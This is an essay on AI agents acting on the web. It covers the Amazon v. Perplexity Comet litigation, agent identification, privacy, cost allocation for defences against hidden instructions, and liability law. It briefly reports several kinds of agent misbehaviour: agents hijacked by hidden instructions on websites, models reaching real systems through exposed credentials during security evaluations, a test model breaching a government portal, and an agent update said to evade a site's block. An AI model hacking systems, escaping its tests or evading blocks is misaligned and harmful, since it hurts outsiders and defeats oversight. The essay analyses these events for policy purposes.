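Identification matters most when a site wants to refuse a particular agent, as Amazon did with one made by Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's logged-in Amazon account. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the customer's computer carries out those instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

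Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes at length, says Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and that Comet instead sent Chrome's User-Agent line so that its agent would pass for a person. The complaint also warns that attackers could hijack the agent to steal customers' data, and that Comet spoils the shopping experience. For example, Amazon (2025) had told Perplexity in a letter a few days before suing that Comet didn't offer customers the option of adding a product to a delivery already on its way.

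According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint also alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it.

Perplexity replied that the agent has the rights of the customer who uses it. It wrote that Amazon does not believe in a person's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf" (reported by Customer Experience Dive). It also said that Comet stores passwords only on the customer's device, and that Amazon's real concern was losing the chance to show customers advertisements and sponsored results (post quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

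Educated Guesswork defends Comet's use of Chrome's name in its User-Agent line, since Vivaldi and Brave do much the same to keep websites working. That is a fair answer to the accusation of lying, but it doesn't explain the August update, if the allegation is true. Web Bot Auth would also weaken the defence in future, because its signature goes in separate headers. Comet could keep Chrome's line for compatibility and still announce its agent.

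Perplexity has a practical reason not to identify its agent. Amazon said publicly that agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, and it had already asked Perplexity to stay out. An agent that identified itself would have been easier to block.

### What the courts have decided

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The Act lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

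On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that let people manage several social networks in one place. Power Ventures had kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook told it to stop, and the courts held it liable.

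Within about a week, two appeals judges suspended the order (SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026)). On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals court ruling on how the hacking law applies to agents.

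The panel reasoned that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Access means entering a computer system, and only the customer's browser had entered Amazon's. The panel therefore concluded that the customer accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's help. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent.

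Before cancelling the order, the panel had to compare the harm to each side. It considered Amazon's evidence about security risks and a worse shopping experience relatively weak, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*. Keeping the order would have limited consumers' choice and hurt Perplexity, which had invested heavily in the product.

The decision is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and they left open whether the access was authorised and whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that a developer with more control over its agent might still count as the one accessing a site.

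On 18 August, Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

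The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions of use. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, though Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a signature, at least at first, but Perplexity's update in August 2025 suggests that such blocks may not last.

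### Who answers for the agent

Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the agent stops working as soon as someone cuts its connection to Perplexity, so the customer can't be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that this is only because of how Perplexity chose to build Comet. It says a smaller model could run on the customer's own computer without connecting to Perplexity, and Amazon would object just as much.

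But the same essay points out that Perplexity can update the browser remotely, and that nothing technical stops a company in its position from sending instructions the customer never asked for. The resulting requests would also come from her computer. So where a request comes from doesn't reliably show who decided on it, even if it was enough to settle what "access" means in this law.

The ruling gives developers a reason to run agents on the user's computer, where Web Bot Auth is awkward to use because somebody would soon extract a private key hidden in every copy of a browser. Perplexity could instead keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but this would involve its servers more closely in every visit.

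It also leaves customers exposed. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks in a comment there where customers stand if Perplexity isn't the one accessing the site. Amazon could in principle pursue them for breaking its terms. It already knows who they are because they have to log in, but it can't reliably tell which of their purchases an agent made. A signature would let it do so. Customers would then need to be able to show that a particular purchase was the agent's mistake or an attacker's doing, so the agent's records would matter to them too.

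### Privacy and small developers

Requiring agents to identify themselves makes their users easier to track. If a large company runs the traveller's agent, the agent's signature shows only that she is one of millions of customers. But if she runs an open-source agent from her own domain, its signature effectively identifies her to every site she visits, and those sites could combine their records.

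Pseudonyms in delegation tokens don't solve this, because the operator's domain appears beside them. Another approach is to leave out the identity. Cloudflare, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, has announced Private Access Control Tokens, which Galilee, Papper and Galloni's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes as a way for one site to vouch anonymously for a visitor to another. A shop where the traveller has bought things for years could issue a token, and her agent could present it to the airline. The airline would learn only that some site vouches for her. This suits a site that wants to keep out floods of fake visitors, but it gives up accountability, since the airline couldn't tell from the token whom to contact about the 40 seats. It also does little for someone with no history at any participating site.

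A small developer can publish a key for almost nothing, but getting sites to recognise it is much harder. Because a new domain is cheap, a site can't safely trust an unknown operator, and many site owners will admit the few well-known operators and refuse everyone else. Thousands of unconnected people may also run the same open-source agent. If they all share a key, one person's abuse gets everyone blocked, and if each has a separate key, none of them has much of a reputation.

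Bandara and colleagues propose limiting how fast an agent can make requests instead of blocking agents outright, so an unknown agent could start slowly and still get in. Rate limits would suit a page of fares better than a payment form, where one bad request can cause harm. Galilee and colleagues also warn that a few companies could come to control identity and payments for everyone else. Cloudflare sells such services and would benefit from any scheme that makes sites check agents, though it says anyone can implement the standards it uses.

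### Shops that compete with the agents they refuse

Amazon has its own shopping agents. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* mentions Rufus, a shopping chatbot, and "Buy For Me", a feature that buys products from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In August 2025 Amazon also used robots.txt to disallow bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A rule requiring every agent to identify itself would help Amazon keep out its rivals just as much as it would help protect its customers.

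Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for its food. Perplexity's comparison with a personal assistant seems closer in one respect, because Comet shops for a single customer who already has an account, and a restaurant doesn't usually object if a customer sends a friend to collect her dinner. But unlike a friend, Comet sends pictures of the customer's account pages to a company that serves many other people, so Amazon has some reason to ask what happens to those pictures.

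The security argument for excluding agents is weaker than it looks. Amazon couldn't tell from a signature that a hidden instruction had taken over an agent, and Educated Guesswork doubts that this risk by itself explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browsers have serious flaws too. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could still take milder measures than a ban, such as asking customers to confirm any order placed by an agent, or suspending one version of Comet until Perplexity had fixed a known flaw.

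Bandara and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and, in return, to have the same access as the people they represent. Amazon also wants agents to identify themselves, but it keeps the right to refuse them. If a law required identification without limiting refusals, a dominant shop could choose which agents its customers may use. Requiring shops to admit every agent that identifies itself would be too much for small sites that can't afford the traffic. Requiring the largest shops to apply the same published conditions to their own agents and to outside agents would avoid both problems, although somebody would have to enforce it.

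Requiring agents to identify themselves affects more than rival companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute told the appeals court that journalists and researchers study online platforms with automated tools that, like Comet, often work through accounts volunteered by users. A platform under investigation has an obvious reason to refuse these tools once it can recognise them.

### Disabled people's agents

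A CAPTCHA checks for human abilities such as sight, which Bandara and colleagues describe as using biology as a credential. A blind customer may use an agent because she can't see the puzzle or the airline's calendar. She doesn't have to tell a website that she uses a screen reader. Mozilla says in its statement of principles for the web, quoted in Educated Guesswork, that people who browse with assistive technology don't need to ask a site's permission. Requiring agents to identify themselves would take some of that freedom from people who depend on agents.

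Sites could make an exception for assistive agents, but any scraper could claim to be one. Requiring proof would force a customer to disclose her disability to every shop she visits. An anonymous token would be better because it could let her agent skip the CAPTCHA without revealing why she uses an agent, as long as other customers' agents use the same tokens. A site that refuses all agents would still shut her out, so she also needs the site to offer another way to buy the ticket, such as a page that works with her screen reader.

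## Who pays in each case, and who could prevent harm most cheaply

The work, the cost and the benefit fall on different parties in each of the eight cases:

| Case | Who acts | Who pays | Who benefits | What it guarantees | What partial adoption achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against hidden instructions | Model developers | Developers and their customers | People whose agents use the trained model | Nothing certain, but attacks succeed less often | Protects users of trained models only |
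| CaMeL | Deployers | Deployers, and users whose tasks fail | The deployer's users | The agent can't break a written policy, if the code is correct | Protects each adopter's users |
| Limited credentials and sandboxes | Deployers, and services that issue narrow tokens | Deployers | Users, and outsiders the agent might harm | The agent can't exceed its access, if the boundary has no gap | Contains the adopter's agents but nobody else's |
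| Robots.txt | Site owners and crawler operators | Site owners, in traffic and lost visitors | Site owners, when crawlers comply | Nothing | Turns away only the crawlers that comply |
| Accessibility standards | Site owners | Site owners | Disabled visitors, and some agents | Nothing about security | Helps visitors to the sites that comply |
| Machine-readable standards | Site owners, browsers and search engines | Site owners, and sponsors of free certificates | Visitors, search engines and the sites | An encrypted connection to the right domain (HTTPS only) | Helps each adopter if a browser or search engine rewards it |
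| WebMCP and permission files | Site owners, and makers of browsers and agents | Site owners, Google and Microsoft | Agent companies, their users, and shops that gain sales | Inputs of the right form, and click limits in software that checks them | Works only where both the site and the agent support it |
| Agent identification | Agent operators and sites | Operators, sites, and users who lose privacy | Sites, and agents with a good record | Which operator sent a request | Lets sites favour known agents, but may shut out honest newcomers |

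Parties whose own customers benefit, such as deployers, are the most likely to work on preventing harm, but it may cost society less if someone else does it.

### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi worked out a way to compare these costs in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). As Coleman explains in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general. Courts had usually asked whether one person should compensate another for a particular harm. Calabresi's main answer was to minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. If a precaution costs £10 and prevents £5 of expected harm, society is better off without it. He also counted the extra hardship when a loss falls on someone who can't absorb it, and the cost of running courts and insurance.

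The least-cost avoider is the party that could prevent an accident most cheaply. If it knows it will have to pay for the accident, it will take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm, and nobody else has to spend anything. For example, when two barges are about to collide, only one of them needs to change speed.

With agents, the least-cost avoider depends on the harm. The deployer is the least-cost avoider for an oversized payment because it can set a cap with a few lines of code, while the airline is for a mislabelled date field. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers a brokerage that uses a general-purpose model. The brokerage already employs people who know securities law, so it can probably prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer.

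### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose there are two ways to stop agents from obeying hidden instructions on websites. Ten developers could spend $100 million each on training, for a total of $1 billion, or the owners of 20 million websites could spend $500 each on removing hidden text, for a total of $10 billion. The developers are the least-cost avoiders because their total is lower, even though each would pay 200,000 times as much as a site owner.

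Now suppose five hosting platforms run 95% of the sites and can each clean all of their customers' pages for $20 million. The platforms would spend $100 million and the owners of the remaining million sites would spend $500 million. The total of $600 million is less than the cost of training the models. If the platforms ran only 80% of the sites, the owners of the other four million would spend $2 billion, and training would again be cheaper. The two approaches cost the same when the platforms run 91% of the sites.

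In the example so far, both measures stop every attack. Suppose instead that training stops 90% of attacks and that cleaning a site stops 95% of the attacks placed there. Suppose also that attacks would cause $20 billion of harm if nobody acted, that attackers spread them evenly over all the sites, and that the two measures fail independently.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total |
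|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Every site owner | $10 billion | $1 billion | $11 billion |
| Ten developers | $1 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Five platforms | $0.1 billion | $1.95 billion | $2.05 billion |
| Developers and platforms | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.3 billion |

The cheapest option now is for both the developers and the platforms to act. Once the developers have acted, the platforms can prevent another $1.8 billion of harm for $100 million. Asking the other million owners to act too wouldn't be worth it, because they would spend $500 million to prevent less than $100 million of harm.

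In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) reserve that term for accidents in which one party's precaution makes the other's unnecessary. They also mention a looser meaning, in which each additional precaution should come from whoever gets the most benefit for the money. The looser meaning suits AI agents better, because no single safeguard works every time.

The result also depends on assumptions about attackers and costs. If the attacks that get past the platforms' cleaning are the same ones that fool trained models, the platforms prevent almost no extra harm. Attackers could also move to the million sites that nobody cleans. The estimate of $500 per site may be too low if owners have to rebuild pages, given that the US Justice Department expected its accessibility rule to cost public bodies $16.9 billion in the first year.

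### When each party waits for the other

Making the least-cost avoider pay works only if the parties know in advance which of them it is. Suppose a developer could prevent a £100 loss for £40 and a comparison site could prevent it for £60, but neither knows the other's costs. Each thinks the other is 50% likely to act and that, if neither does, a court is 50% likely to blame it. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of £25 for each, which is less than either would spend on prevention, so neither acts and the £100 loss happens.

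Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety". A party that takes care pays the whole cost, but its care also reduces the other party's liability. They find that regulation works better than liability here, because a regulator can fine a party for omitting a precaution even if no accident follows. They acknowledge that they are describing an ideal regulator, one that companies haven't captured. A real regulator would also have to decide which precaution to require, and new attacks could soon make a detailed rule obsolete.

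Their other solution is to let a party that takes precautions recover the cost. A hosting platform that cleaned its customers' pages could then bill the companies whose agents read them.

### Whether those who profit from agents should pay

Many people would think it fairer for the companies that profit from agents to pay than for each site owner to spend $500, even if the owners could do the work for less.

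Courts already have some ways to act on this idea. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes legal scholars' proposals to use the doctrine of unjust enrichment, which lets a court take away profits a company made unjustly at other people's expense. This could help when many people each suffer a small loss. If an agent company's traffic costs each of 100,000 small sites £50, none is likely to sue, but the company may have gained a great deal.

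Companies can also spread a cost more easily than victims can. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) suggests his reasoning applies to most companies that train or deploy AI. In the invented example, a $1 billion training cost spread over 500 million users would come to $2 each.

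Coleman considers the discussion of justice and fairness the weakest part of Calabresi's book. Calabresi treats accidents as costs, but some of them are also wrongs. A householder can often prevent a burglary more cheaply than anyone else by fitting a better lock, but the burglar still owes her for what he took. Similarly, even if Services Australia could have fixed the flaw in its Medicare portal for less than OpenAI would have spent on containing its agent, that wouldn't make the agency responsible for the breach.

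One party can do the work while another pays for it. Let's Encrypt did much of the work of encrypting the web, and its sponsors paid. Agent companies could likewise pay hosting platforms to clean pages, and the $100 million would be a bargain for them if it let them sell a safer product.

The main objection is that sometimes only the target can stop an attack. Charging developers for the harm doesn't help if the attacker uses a model whose developer can't be charged, or one its developer never trained to refuse.

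### Attackers who choose their own models

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for security testing that lets a model search for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC largely attributed the attacks' speed, scale and low cost to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

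A traveller can choose an agent whose model resists hidden instructions, so its developer's training protects her. But training a model to refuse to hack protects a hospital only from attackers who use that model. If nine of ten equally capable models refuse and the tenth doesn't, attackers will use the tenth. So unless the hospital secures its own systems, its safety depends on the most permissive model.

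The NCSC found that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. But attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The same precautions protect against agents that escape from their developers' tests. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic means such as exposed credentials. If a hospital replaces an exposed key, neither a criminal nor a research model can use the old one.

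Much of this work was overdue. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. It would be unfair to charge developers for replacing a password that an organisation should have replaced ten years ago. But AI has made the work more urgent, and organisations that never bought an agent have to pay for it too.

Developers can still help by finding and closing resold accounts. Those that publish open models can also test, before release, what an attacker could do with them, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. These measures make attacks harder or more expensive, which may deter some criminals.

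### Who is liable for what an agent does

Software can't pay compensation, so a person or company has to. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that designers and operators might point to an agent's autonomy to avoid blame. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him.

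Juries may be less consistent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* examined how mock jurors reassign an AI system's share of the fault to the people and companies involved. Some of that share can move to the user or the victim instead of the deployer, which the paper calls "blame leakage". For example, a juror might assign 40% of the blame for a £600 loss to the AI, 30% to the deployer, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If the deployer absorbs the AI's share, the victim can recover £540. If the deployer, user and victim absorb it in proportion to their own fault, the victim's share rises to about 17% and she can recover £500.

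In the United States, most claims would depend on negligence. Under a test named after the judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. In the earlier spending-limit example, a £200 cap reduced the expected loss per attack from £25 to £1. If one task in 1,000 meets such an attack, the cap saves 2.4p per task. The cap costs almost nothing, so a deployer that left it out would probably be negligent. A confirmation prompt is harder to justify. If it takes ten seconds of a user's time, worth £12 an hour, it costs 3.3p per task.

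*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that the developer is generally the least-cost avoider because it chooses the training data and safeguards and can include the cost in its price. But Herbosch would hold users responsible when they understand a tool's limits and ignore them, such as a doctor who treats a patient solely on a chatbot's advice. He thinks a user's responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed decision.

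American product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by production defects without proof of fault. But courts usually treat a harmful AI output as a design defect, so the victim has to show that the developer could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data like a production defect.

He also suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice for cases where nobody can tell whether more care would have prevented the harm. The court awards the loss multiplied by the probability that more care would have prevented it. If a developer negligently skipped training that stops 90% of hidden instructions, a traveller who lost £150 would receive £135.

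Responsibility is especially unclear when an agent plans a task over many steps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao would therefore distinguish between simple tools, agents that drift off course by themselves, and agents that plan with their users. The think tank interface proposes sorting agents by their autonomy, as British law does with self-driving cars. While the car drives itself, responsibility for how it drives moves from the person inside to the manufacturer or software developer.

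### New rules in Europe and the United States

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The reasoning behind the directive, given in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treats AI providers as manufacturers but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption protects volunteers, but it also means that victims of attacks using some models will have no one to claim from under the directive.

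The directive wouldn't help with the seat deposit either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. For now, a spending limit may protect people who let agents handle their money better than the new directive.

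The European Commission proposed broader AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new liability law, and one Green member wants it to cover testing and development. Such coverage would matter to victims like Services Australia, because the model that breached its portal was never on the market. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

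The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm. It gives deployers duties such as human oversight and record-keeping, mainly for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. The EU has delayed those rules. Developers of the most capable models can follow a code of practice. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies that follow it must decide who inside the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each serious risk, and give those people enough staff, money and computing power. Assigning these roles might have helped when OpenAI's staff were unsure whether to stop a test, but it doesn't compensate anyone outside the company.

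American lawmakers are considering tougher rules for developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make agent operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Its prospects are uncertain because Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Another group of senators has discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

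Some harm will remain even when everyone is careful. *Liability for Robots* proposes that operators and victims pay for accidents they cause through negligence, and that manufacturers pay for the rest. A traveller who set a sensible limit and still lost £150 could claim the money from the agent's maker, which would have a reason to invest in better training. For physical harm, Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with the cost included in the product's price. It reaches a different conclusion for financial and legal AI.

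Critics worry that liability would discourage useful products. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that American software has grown quickly partly because it has mostly escaped liability, and that lawsuits could stop that growth. Herbosch accepts part of the argument, because early products can lead to public benefits that their makers can't charge for. But if nobody is liable, the people an agent harms pay for those benefits. If society wants to subsidise AI, using public money would be fairer than leaving the cost with the people who lose their savings.

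### Secure by design

For several years, governments have been trying to move responsibility for ordinary software from users to makers. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, including the NCSC, published "secure by design" guidance in which they asked manufacturers to take ownership of their customers' security. For example, if a company sells a million cameras with the default password "admin", every customer has to change it, and many won't. The manufacturer could solve the problem once by giving each camera its own password. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to impose wider security duties on makers from December 2027.

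For agents, the same principle would mean shipping them with narrow permissions, a spending limit and separate credentials for each task. Users could relax these settings but wouldn't have to know about them. Like training, these defaults would move work from millions of users to a few companies, but they would do so by restricting the agent's environment. OpenAI's advice to read every confirmation carefully leaves more of the work with users.

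Secure defaults can't protect a website from an agent whose maker has ignored them. They also don't help much if they make the product so inconvenient that users turn them all off, so makers have to choose limits that most people will accept.

### What governments should provide

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of the systems that agents need. People prefer agents they can control, which gives developers a reason to offer spending limits and undo functions. Websites also have a reason to support identification, since they want to keep out harmful bots without losing customers.

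Chan thinks only one task clearly requires governments. If a business wants its agent to show an official ID, the government has to let others check that the ID is genuine. This would be fairly cheap for countries that already have digital IDs.

Government involvement is also easier to justify for risks that affect many companies at once, such as a hidden instruction on a supplier's website that hijacks the same stock-management agent at every business using it. Companies could share anonymised data to detect such failures early, or agree on "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents in an emergency. But customers rarely choose an agent because it reduces risks to the whole economy, and competitors may not want to share information. American regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock markets only after the 1987 crash.

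Chan recommends that governments mostly monitor the situation for now. Consumer protection agencies could test new agents, and cybersecurity agencies could help organisations find weaknesses. If private systems turned out to be unsafe or unfair, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, could regulate them, or could set up institutions to provide what is missing. Chan warns that governments may lack the technical skill to build these systems, and that people may avoid government-built ones for fear of surveillance.

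This division of work is reasonable for protections that customers want. It is less convincing for harm to outsiders, because Hugging Face and Services Australia weren't choosing which agent to buy. OpenAI had no commercial reason to protect them by containing its tests, apart from its reputation and the threat of new laws. Monitoring works only if governments learn about incidents promptly, so a duty to report breaches seems worth having even under Chan's cautious approach.

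### The power of companies that enforce rules for everyone

In the worked example, five platforms could protect 95% of websites for a tenth of what the developers would spend. Any company that can protect websites this way can also make decisions for all of them. Cloudflare, for example, can already use its default settings to control which agents reach many new sites.

Chowdhury points out that a publisher on Cloudflare's free plan can admit bots according to their purpose and ask them to pay, while one that runs its own server has only a text file. Cloudflare also handles the payments in its trial of paid crawling and publishes some of the most widely used figures on how much AI companies take from websites. It has a commercial interest in all of these activities, though it may do them well.

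An intermediary's mistakes also affect many sites at once. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file in Cloudflare's bot-detection system disrupted many websites, including ChatGPT and X, for about three hours. Visitors can go elsewhere when a single site makes such a mistake, but if an intermediary wrongly blocks a small company's agent, the company may lose access to much of the web.

Some companies that set rules for agents also sell their own. Chan warned that such a company could allow its preferred agents more requests or secretly exempt them from checks meant for bots, but considered it too early to know whether this would happen. Amazon's refusal to admit Comet and Muse while it runs its own shopping agents is a reason to watch more closely, though Amazon was controlling access to its own shop, not to other people's websites.

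Breaking up the intermediaries would lose much of the savings that make them useful. Governments could instead require the largest ones to publish their rules, explain why they blocked an agent, and offer a quick appeal. Site owners also need a practical way to leave. Chowdhury's terms.txt could provide one, although many small owners would still prefer that someone else enforce their terms.

The oversight an intermediary needs depends on what it decides. A hosting platform that strips invisible text from reviews can apply the same rule to every page, and a site owner can check the result. Deciding which agents are trustworthy takes more judgement and can put a competitor out of business.
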